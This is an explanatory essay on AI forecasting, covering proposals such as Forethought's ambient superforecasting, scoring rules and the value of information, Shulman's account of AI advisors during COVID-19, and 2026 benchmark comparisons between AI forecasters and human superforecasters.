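# Would better AI forecasts and advice improve collective decisions and leave people free to choose?

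## What is being proposed, and what do its terms mean?

AI forecasting uses language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely future events are. A forecast gives a probability or a range of values for something not yet known, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a price rise of between 2% and 4% next year. Meteorologists, economists and intelligence analysts have long made forecasts, and good ones take skill and hours of work. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with added steps for searching and analysing, that produces forecasts in minutes.

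Some writers on the long-term future think that this fall in cost matters for how societies make decisions. They propose letting anyone facing a choice ask an AI forecaster what each option would probably lead to, and then decide for themselves. A voter could ask about two candidates, a health minister about two vaccine programmes, a couple about getting married. Nobody would tell them what to want, and options would stay available even if their forecasts were unfavourable. They argue that if the forecasts were accurate and enough people used them, people would make fewer choices that they later regret, and governments would make fewer large mistakes.

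The most detailed version is in *Design sketches* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. *Design sketches* describes "ambient superforecasting", a system that people would ask about the future much as they use a search engine. The system first turns a loose question into several precise ones. For each of these, it looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for what makes this case different, and produces a probability. It then uses the results to answer what the person meant to ask. A companion tool would compare two actions by simulating many possible courses of events. Forethought thinks that people with such tools would be "better able to make decisions in their own best interests". It also warns that schemers could use them, but its best guess is that the good would outweigh the harm.

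### A trial with the common cold

Scott Alexander gives an example of an AI forecaster in use in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know how likely it was to succeed. "Success" is too vague to forecast, so he asked for the probability that the rate of these infections in the United States would halve by 2040. He put the question to an AI forecaster that the company FutureSearch had offered to let him try. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate AI agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7%.

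The answer came with 212 sources and an explanation, which may be more useful than the number to somebody deciding whether to donate. The explanation listed four obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work against them have failed. Under the project's own timetable, a product would reach the market in five to seven years at the earliest. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The United States does not count colds systematically, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate. The project has to get past all four obstacles, so its chances of passing each one multiply together. If the obstacles were independent and it had an even chance of passing each, its overall chance would be only about 6%.

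Alexander then tried a rival system, Preseen, which gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (one of the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) told him 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody will know the answer until 2040, and two AI systems that draw on the same websites can easily make the same mistake. The tendency of different judges to be wrong in the same direction on the same question is called correlated error. The difference in price is much more certain. Alexander reckons that a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks, which is why only a few institutions ever hire one.

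### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether or not the rate of colds halves, that one result cannot prove the 7% forecast right or wrong, since events with a 7% chance do happen about one time in fourteen. Judging forecasts requires a long record, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about 80% happen.

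The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score. Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) as a score that gave forecasters no reason to report probabilities other than the ones they believed. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

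Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states f, she should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second part does not depend on f, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so she gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating her actual belief. If p is 0.8, stating 80% gives an average score of 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

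The score also rewards something that calibration leaves out. In Brier's worked example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster who announced 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone wondering when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21, while the real forecasts, which went up and down with the signs of rain, scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because he added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain". Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, do the same, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.)

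On the common cold question, the two systems' forecasts of 7% and 8.8% would score roughly 0.005 and 0.008 if infections do not halve. It is hard to judge from one question which system forecasts better, and distinguishing skill from luck takes a great many questions.

### Who superforecasters are

Tournaments supply those questions. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a contest between five academic teams. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that by the contest's end in 2015, more than 25,000 forecasters had made well over a million predictions on matters such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had launched the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014)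 reports that each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams.

The superforecasters did not drift back towards the average from one year to the next. Some of the experts whom the project consulted had predicted that they would, because if thousands of people guess at random, some will look brilliant for a year and ordinary the next. In the second year, the averaged forecasts of sixty superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth. Mellers and colleagues, who followed 743 participants across 199 events, also found forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time". The best forecasters reasoned well from patterns, knew more about politics, were willing to change their minds and revised their forecasts often. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from being told that they were super,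 a possibility that Tetlock and colleagues left for later experiments.

Ordinary participants were fairly well calibrated too. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3%, or 1% among those who had both training and a team. An hour of training halved a person's overconfidence over the following year. These results are encouraging for human judgement, though most of the questions resolved within months. AI forecasters have this record to match. As of May 2026, the professional forecasters on the website Metaculus still beat individual bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

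### Forecasting, recommending and deciding

An AI advisor is an AI system that helps someone decide by forecasting, explaining or recommending. A system could also make the decision itself. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing these roles.

A system that forecasts might tell a patient with a damaged knee that surgery gives her a 70% chance of running again within a year and a 4% chance of a serious complication, while physiotherapy gives her a 50% chance of running again and no risk of such a complication (these numbers are invented). A system that recommends also advises her to have the surgery. A system that decides makes the choice for her and books the operation.

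Getting from the odds to the recommendation takes something that the odds do not contain, which is how much she minds a complication compared with how much she wants to run. Decision theorists write the expected value of an option as the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. Let running again be worth 100 to her and a complication cost her c. Surgery is then worth 70 − 0.04c and physiotherapy is worth 50, and the two are level when c is 500. If a complication would be more than five times as bad for her as running would be good, she should choose physiotherapy. Another patient with the same knee and the same forecast could rightly choose surgery. A forecaster may well know the probabilities better than either of them, but the values are theirs to supply. (The probabilities have to be causal forecasts, which give the chance of an outcome if she made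 the choice and everything before it stayed the same; a conditional forecast gives the chance of the outcome in those cases where the choice occurs, and the two can differ.)

In Alexander's examples, the AI mostly sticks to forecasting. He thinks an AI asked how to vote should describe what the world might look like under each candidate and discuss with the voter which world is better, but not name a candidate. Asked "should I marry this person?", it might estimate an 85% chance of divorce within five years, but it would not answer yes or no.

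The argument is a defence of AI forecasting. It allows for some AI recommendations, but not for AI making the decisions. Recommendations fit it most easily when they serve a goal the person has set, and when the person can see the underlying forecasts and ignore the advice without penalty. Forethought has sketched AI helpers of roughly this kind, including "guardian angels" that would warn people when they are about to do something they might regret.

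In practice, forecasting, advising and deciding overlap. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed scenarios of advanced AI, described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours how AI advisors might have helped governments through COVID-19. In his account, they forecast things such as how the pandemic would affect a president's chances of re-election. They also recommend specific actions, such as which regulation to cancel and which official to replace to get a vaccine sooner. Shulman suggests that a local official who is afraid of raising the alarm can follow the AI's advice because doing so protects him from blame. That official still signs the order, but it is hard to say that he is deciding. Alexander also blurs the line between advising and deciding when he hopes for advisors "telling us what to do, what policies to vote for".

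Even a bare forecast involves choosing which question to answer. A system that reports the 85% chance of divorce instead of, say, the chance that the couple will be glad of the years they had suggests to them what they ought to care about.

### Freedom of choice, autonomy and self-government

People may mean different things when they ask whether such a tool would leave them free. Freedom of choice means having several options that other people don't block or penalise. A commuter has it if he can drive, cycle or take the bus and nobody fines him for any of them.

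Autonomy means choosing for reasons that you have weighed and accept as your own. A school-leaver who trains as a nurse because she has thought about the work and wants it is choosing autonomously. If she does it because her parents lied to her about how artists live, her choice is not autonomous, even though the art school would still have taken her. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) also defines autonomy by contrasting reasons that people take as their own with the products of manipulation. The encyclopedia's current entry separates autonomy from freedom, but acknowledges that some philosophers' conceptions of freedom come close to autonomy.

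Self-government is a group's authority to set its own aims and make its own decisions. The members of a housing co-operative exercise it when they vote on whether to spend the repair fund on the roof or the lift. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* quotes Rousseau's formula for moral freedom, "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". The formula applies equally well to the co-operative and to a single person.

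The same tool can preserve one of these and damage another. A careers service might show the school-leaver every course open to her but select the most frightening forecasts for the courses its sponsor dislikes. She would keep all her options, but the slanted selection would undermine her autonomy. Or the commuter might get an honest forecast of his accident risk, weigh it and still prefer to cycle, and his insurer might then use the same forecast to charge cyclists more. He would have decided for his own reasons, but the higher charge would penalise one of his options.

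Every member of the co-operative might receive accurate forecasts about the roof and the lift and consider them carefully, but the managers might then cancel the vote and carry out whichever repair the system ranks higher. The group would no longer govern itself, even though nobody had interfered with any member's reasoning. The case is harder if the members voted to hand the decision over. Whether they still govern themselves then depends largely on whether they could take the decision back, and after ten years there may be nobody left in the building who can judge a builder's estimate. They would then be in a state of dependence, which means relying on an advisor that a person or institution can no longer question or do without.

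## Why would accurate forecasts make a society wiser?

The argument that AI forecasts would make people wiser and leave them free has five premises:

1. The forecasts are accurate.
2. They concern the consequences of the options that people have.
3. People use them when they decide.
4. People can obtain them and check them.
5. Aims and final decisions stay with people.

The first four support the claim that people would choose better. The fifth, and to a lesser extent the fourth, supports the claim that they would still be choosing for themselves.

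Any of the five can fail while the others hold. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier might have an excellent forecast of the winter's rainfall but no idea how much a barrier would help. The council might have the right forecast and ignore it. The only people able to check the forecast might work for the firm that sells barriers. Or the national government might build a barrier wherever the chance of a flood exceeds a set threshold, whatever the residents want.

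### What a forecast is worth to one decision-maker

Suppose the barrier costs $30 million and would stop any flood. Without it, a flood would do $100 million of damage, and the chance of a flood is 20%. If the town doesn't build, its expected loss is 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. That is less than the price of the barrier, so a town that only wants to minimize its expected costs should not build. Building becomes worthwhile once the chance of a flood passes 30%.

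Now the town consults a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a flood one time in five and a 10% chance otherwise. These forecasts average 20%, the same as the town's own estimate. After a forecast of 60%, the town builds and pays $30 million. After a forecast of 10%, it doesn't build and expects to lose $10 million. Before it hears the forecast, its expected cost is therefore 0.2 × $30 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $14 million, so consulting the forecaster saves it $6 million on average.

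A forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision. Suppose another forecaster says 15% half the time and 25% the other half. She is also well calibrated, and her Brier score is slightly better than that of someone who always says 20%. But her forecasts are of no use to this town, which would not build the barrier after either one.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let V(a, k) be the probability of receiving forecast k, times the expected value of action a given that forecast. Somebody who decides without the forecast has to pick one action for every case. Each action's expected value is the sum of V(a, k) over all k, and the best she can expect is the largest of these sums. Somebody who waits can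 pick the best action for each forecast, so she expects the sum, over all k, of the largest V(a, k) for each k. This second amount is never smaller than the first, and it is larger if different forecasts call for different actions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax system for each American state will raise at least as much total income as one that has to impose the same system on all of them.

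Forecasts rarely make anything certain, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's proof to information that only shifts probabilities.

A forecaster's value depends on the decision. The table includes a second town, which could stop the same flood with $5 million of sandbags and so should buy them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Expected cost with a $30m barrier | Expected cost with $5m of sandbags |
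|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0.16 | $20m | $5m |
| 15% or 25%, equally often | 0.1575 | $20m | $5m |
| 0% one time in five, otherwise 25% | 0.15 | $20m | $4m |
| 60% one time in five, otherwise 10% | 0.12 | $14m | $5m |
| Always right (0% or 100%) | 0 | $6m | $1m |

The forecaster who was worth $6 million to the other town is worth nothing to the sandbag town, which would buy sandbags whether the chance of a flood was 10% or 60%. The forecaster who can sometimes rule out a flood would be more useful to it, even though her Brier score is worse. So a forecaster who ranks higher on a leaderboard isn't necessarily more useful for a particular decision.

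Some forecasters are better than others for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that this is true when scrambling the better forecaster's reports could produce the worse one's. For example, if one forecaster says either 60% or 10% and another says either 25% or 15%, someone who hears the first could imitate the second by replacing 60% with 25% three times in four, replacing 10% with 25% seven times in sixteen, and saying 15% the rest of the time. Nobody could gain from having the scrambled version instead. For questions with two possible answers, such as flood or no flood, Blackwell also proved that if neither forecaster's reports are a scrambled version of the other's, each forecaster is better for some decisions. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a more general proof.

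### The conditions on Good's result

Good's result is about expected outcomes, so it allows for bad luck. A forecast of 60% will be followed by no flood four times in ten, and the town will then have spent $30 million for nothing. The information also has to be free. Ahmed and Salow count lost time and opportunities as well as money, and even a perfect forecast is useless if it arrives after the flood.

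The decision-maker also has to know how far to trust the forecaster. Suppose floods follow only 25% of the forecasts that give a 60% chance of flooding, and 18.75% of those that give a 10% chance. A town that believed the forecasts would build one time in five and pay an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 18.75 = $21 million, which is more than the $20 million it would pay with no forecaster. A town that knew the forecaster's record would ignore him and pay the $20 million. The argument therefore needs the first premise or, failing that, the fourth.

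Good's proof also requires that getting the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Public forecasts can also change the situation, because other people hear them and react. In some settings, giving everybody more information leaves everybody worse off, so a theorem about one person's decision doesn't automatically apply to a society.

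Ahmed and Salow have a more surprising objection to Good's theorem. If you glance at a clock with no markings, you learn roughly where the hand is pointing without knowing exactly what you have learned. They construct bets on which a rational person should expect such a glance to mislead her. This is probably a small problem for AI forecasts, because somebody who reads "60%" on a screen knows which number she has read.

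AI makes forecasts much cheaper. The saving hardly matters for the flood barrier, because the good forecaster was worth $6 million, far more than a team of human superforecasters would have charged. A fall in price should matter most for small decisions, such as whether a householder should insure against floods. Governments could already afford good forecasts for their largest decisions but seldom bought them, so AI will have to do more than lower the price to improve those decisions.

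### Shulman's account of COVID-19

Carl Shulman thinks accurate forecasts would make a society wiser. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he describes what trustworthy AI advisors would have changed at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, from the years before it to the vaccines. The account of events is his own, and his claims about what would have changed can't be tested.

He estimates that COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion in damage, and thinks spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent the pandemic would have been worthwhile. At those figures, the spending breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point. The money could have paid for a worldwide surveillance network, which might have identified the virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

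Local officials may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. Shulman imagines AI advisors to the national leadership piecing together what was happening from mixed local reports, and forecasting how likely the outbreak was to cost trillions and damage the party's reputation. AI advisors to the local officials would have recommended what was best for the country and given them cover for doing it.

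Testing was delayed in the United States because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, botched its own test and meanwhile stopped anyone else from testing. Shulman thinks that an AI advisor could have shown the president how the delay would hurt his chances of re-election, and that the president would then have overruled the agency.

The last stage is buying vaccines. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks it should have been at least ten times larger. He reckons European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over prices. He also thinks AI advisors would have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and would have pointed out each step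 where officials were likely to cause delays.

In Shulman's pandemic example, people already knew much of this. He says that experts had long expected another great pandemic and that coronaviruses were a leading suspect. Doctors in Wuhan knew they had a strange pneumonia. Shulman also says the people who understood vaccines best were the most inclined to think one could arrive faster than ever before. The forecaster in the flood example supplied a probability that nobody had, whereas the AI in Shulman's example mostly carries knowledge from people who have it to people with power, and gives the powerful a reason to believe it.

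That could still be worth a great deal. A president who hears from ten confident experts can't easily tell which to believe, and he has too few trusted people to follow a programme through every agency. Shulman points out that leaders could benefit without first persuading the public. They could have their own allies build or audit an AI system, and use it to get results they already wanted. But the fourth premise is that people can trust that an AI is honest. Shulman calls this a potentially "critical linchpin" of the scheme, and says that they or someone they trust would have to verify the AI's honesty.

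### Blame and swing voters

A politician who believes a forecast may still have reasons not to act on it. Shulman describes two ways public forecasts could change those reasons.

Fear of blame is one reason an accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a minister can order a vaccine before the trials finish, and knows it has a 70% chance of working. If she buys it and it fails, newspapers will attack her for wasting money, which she counts as a loss of 10. If she doesn't buy it and it works, people will die waiting, but few will trace this back to her, so she counts it as a loss of 2. (These numbers are invented.) Her expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 if she buys and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 if she doesn't. So she doesn't buy the vaccine, even though buying it might be far better for the country.

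Now suppose that a widely trusted AI has publicly forecast that an early order would save many more lives and much more money than it would risk. If she follows the forecast and the vaccine fails, she can point to the forecast, and her loss falls to 3. If she ignores it and the vaccine works, everybody knows she was warned, and her loss rises to 8. Her average loss is now 0.9 if she buys and 5.6 if she refuses, so she buys. The forecast changed her decision by changing how much blame she would face for each mistake, while her estimate of the vaccine's chances stayed the same.

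This mechanism works just as well when the public forecast is wrong, so a minister with better information than the AI would take a large personal risk by acting on it. The mechanism is also in some tension with the fifth premise, since a penalty for ignoring a forecast makes it harder to choose differently. That penalty is easier to defend for a minister, who answers to the public for her decisions, than for a private citizen.

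The other mechanism is elections. Shulman would like voters to be able to ask which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards, and how much of their present trouble the government caused. For example, a voter whose house was wrecked by a hurricane should not blame the president for the storm, but might blame him for a slow rescue. Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters took such answers seriously and switched parties because of them, the political effect could be enormous.

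The arithmetic supports him only if the 5% vote together. If the other 95% of voters split evenly, a party that wins the whole 5% wins the election by 52.5% to 47.5%. But if the 5% split three to two, they add only one percentage point to one side's lead. However good their forecasts are, they may well split if they want different things from a government.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is a contest. During the 2020 campaign the president wanted a vaccine before election day, and his opponents might have asked their own AI advisors how to slow it down. Shulman replied that sabotage helps politicians only if voters blame the wrong people for the results. An opposition that blocks every bill and then campaigns against gridlock relies on voters not working out who caused it. If enough voters could find out, obstruction would lose votes. Both of his mechanisms therefore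 work only if the public takes notice of forecasts.

### Informing many people at once

Scott Alexander's version of the argument, in an Astral Codex Ten post, starts with a single voter. Her AI describes the world under a Vance administration and under a Newsom administration, and leaves the choice to her. He suggests that if one came with a recession and the other with a boom, that might decide her vote.

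Alexander also likes this arrangement because it offers a way for AI to help with controversial questions. AI companies currently train their systems to avoid opinions on these questions, because customers are quick to complain of bias. He thinks this is mostly right but also a waste, since these are the questions on which people most need help. With forecasting, developers can select a method of reasoning because it has a good record of predicting events, then apply it to contested questions without deciding in advance which party's answers it should favour.

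Forethought is more interested in what happens when many people have such tools. Besides forecasts and simulated scenarios, it proposes automated analysis of open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can legally find, such as financial disclosures and past statements. A reader could click on a politician's announcement in a news story and get a page on what the politician stands to gain from it. State intelligence agencies and large companies already pay for this kind of analysis and can take advantage of people who don't have it.

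Suppose the mayor of the flood-prone town announces that the barrier is urgent, and his brother-in-law owns the construction firm. A resident who looks up the odds of a flood and finds that they are 10% may still keep quiet, because she assumes her neighbours believe the mayor. If she knows that they have all seen the same 10%, and that they know she has too, the mayor's story is much harder to sustain. Forethought calls this a common knowledge effect. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) similarly suggests that AI systems with strong track records could help the parties to a negotiation agree on what to expect. Two towns on the same river can't easily share the cost of a barrier if one puts the chance of a flood at 10% and the other at 60%.

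These benefits depend on who has the tools. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting indirectly through better news articles and search results. It also worries that rich users could outmanoeuvre everybody else if more computing power leads to better foresight. It thinks the tools are most likely to do good if they are widely distributed.

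In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience in scenario planning argued that the main benefit of planning exercises often comes from making the relevant people sit in a room and think about the future, and that few may read the resulting document. If so, a council that gets its scenarios from a machine in five minutes may have better scenarios but understand them less well.

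### Which disputes better facts could settle

The flood barrier example also shows how far forecasts could bring people to agree. Suppose a shopkeeper cares only about the $100 million of damage, so he wants the barrier if the chance of a flood is above 30%. A mother who lives by the river fears that somebody will drown and considers a flood as bad as losing $400 million, so she wants the barrier if the chance is above 7.5%. As long as they both believe the chance is 20%, they disagree about whether to build it.

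If a forecaster they both trust gives 60%, they will both want the barrier, without either changing their values. If the forecaster gives 10%, they will still disagree, and arguing further about the odds won't help unless it changes the forecast. A birdwatcher in the same town would oppose the barrier even if a flood were certain. It would destroy a marsh that she values at $90 million, so she counts its full cost as $120 million.

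Political disputes often mix questions of fact with questions of value. During the pandemic, whether a vaccine could be ready within a year was a question of fact. How much schooling children should give up to protect old people was partly a question of value, though estimates of the lost schooling and the deaths at stake would have helped. An honest forecaster could narrow that argument but would have no special authority to settle it.

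Shulman expects better facts to affect arguments about values more than this suggests, because people often defend their values with false claims about the world. He gives the example of men who opposed admitting women to a profession by claiming that women didn't want to enter it. If that had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. He thinks honest AI analysis would refute many such claims and weaken every present-day ideology at least a little. His historical examples are fair, but people who lose a factual argument can also keep their conclusion and find another reason for it, as the birdwatcher might if the marsh proved to have no birds.

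The economist Robin Hanson proposed an earlier way of separating facts from values. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy aggregates both values and information, but handles information badly. *Futarchy* proposes keeping elections for values and using betting markets for facts. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, speculators would bet on which policies would raise it, and the government would adopt the policies the markets favoured.

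Under Hanson's system, voters would have to include everything they cared about in the measure beforehand, because the markets would then choose the policies. Alexander's voter can instead look at the two futures, notice that one bothers her for a reason she hadn't thought of, and vote against it.

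## How accurate are AI forecasts now?

Comparing two futures helps Alexander's voter only if the forecasts are accurate. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about how accurately AI can forecast slow, rare or unprecedented events.

The two main comparisons come from a benchmark called ForecastBench and the forecasting website Metaculus. Both use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, notes that models therefore can't have seen the answers to ForecastBench's questions in their training data.

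### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the benchmark's results as of July 2026. Half the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", taken from sites where people bet on events or post probabilities. The institute thinks market questions are the better test of judgement, because an AI can answer many dataset questions by looking up how the figures changed in the past.

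The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were two systems from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a slightly worse system could easily get a p-value of 0.15.

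Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Seventeen AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions, though that leaderboard was preliminary.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts date from 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare them on market questions, the institute takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the market price's score on the same questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these figures from the public data. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered.

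This comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat both times. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, for example, Cassi's margin is more impressive than it looks. The institute warns that its extrapolation gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, while most of the company's clients need probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the AI systems have matched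 something weaker than what its clients can buy.

The institute shows every forecaster, human or AI, a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test did significantly worse than if they had copied that price. After correcting for the flukes expected in 527 tests, Dominus found no entry that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

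Much of the weaker systems' accuracy also comes from the market price. On the benchmark's 100-point index, where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's plain language models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. This matters because a town considering a flood barrier will rarely find a betting market on its own river. Cassi's system has more research tools than the plain models and would probably do better without a price than they did, but we can't tell from its ForecastBench score how much better.

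### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. It hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

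Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten Pros, does the same for the ten best bots, and compares the two teams. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. Zero means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros (say, 57% instead of 70%). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons.

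| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros were still ahead in summer 2026, but their lead was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be the better one. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

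This is probably the best evidence that AI forecasters have nearly caught up, because the humans were current, skilled and working on the same questions, but it covers only short-range questions. The bots' skill may also be uneven. Metaculus reported that in the spring they were ahead of the Pros on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although the samples were small.

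### The Metaculus Cup

The result that attracted most attention came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and AIs. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who had not been aboard. They earned points for being close to the true answer, and more points the longer they had been close.

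The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. FutureSearch, whose system gave the 7% forecast about colds, came fifth, and its rival Preseen missed the top five.

Luck matters a lot in a contest like this. Suppose it has fifty independent questions, about as many as the Cup, and each event has a true chance of 70%. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The second forecaster is worse, but gets the better Brier score whenever 32 or fewer of the events happen, which is 22% of the time. It would take about 230 questions to reduce that to 5%. With hundreds of entrants, some mediocre forecasters will almost certainly score well by luck.

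The standings change a lot. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a Preseen bot came third in the spring Cup, but the company's Preseen-Chestnut was fortieth partway through the summer contest. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were there again at that point, along with two of the AIs. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, either. A forecaster who works with Preseen calls such tournament wins "exhibition results" in Telling the Future. Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs, which makes it less likely that he was just lucky.

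Betting profits are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander points out that a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for badly wrong prices. An equally accurate but slower person would find fewer of them.

### How people build an AI forecaster

Metaculus runs some simple bots of its own, which show the basic method. Each gives a language model the question, the exact rules for settling it, a summary of recent news and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. It then gives a probability.

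More elaborate systems also research the question. Cassi's system first breaks it into smaller questions and writes search queries for each. It then collects material and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several language models make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring contest for bots, runs several news and web searches at once and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board.

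Combining forecasts helps because different models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast, 75%, scores better, at 0.0625. The Brier score of an average forecast always equals the average of the separate scores minus the variance of the forecasts, which here is 0.15² = 0.0225.

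Combining models gains almost nothing if their forecasts are nearly the same. For this reason, the builder of one successful bot included xAI's Grok, whose forecasts tend to differ from those of other models. But adding bad forecasters doesn't help. In summer 2026, the ten best bots combined were almost level with the Pros, while all 274 bots combined scored −12.08.

Developers can also improve an AI forecaster by testing it on past events. They give it only information that existed before an event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again. A person can't practise on a past election this way because they can't forget who won. But the language model may have learned the outcome in training, so a good record on past events is weaker evidence than a good record on new ones.

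This work gives specialised systems a temporary advantage. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that a well-built system is about nine months ahead of the ordinary language models available at the same time. If that is right, ordinary chatbots with access to the news may soon forecast as well as today's specialised systems.

### How much better could forecasts get?

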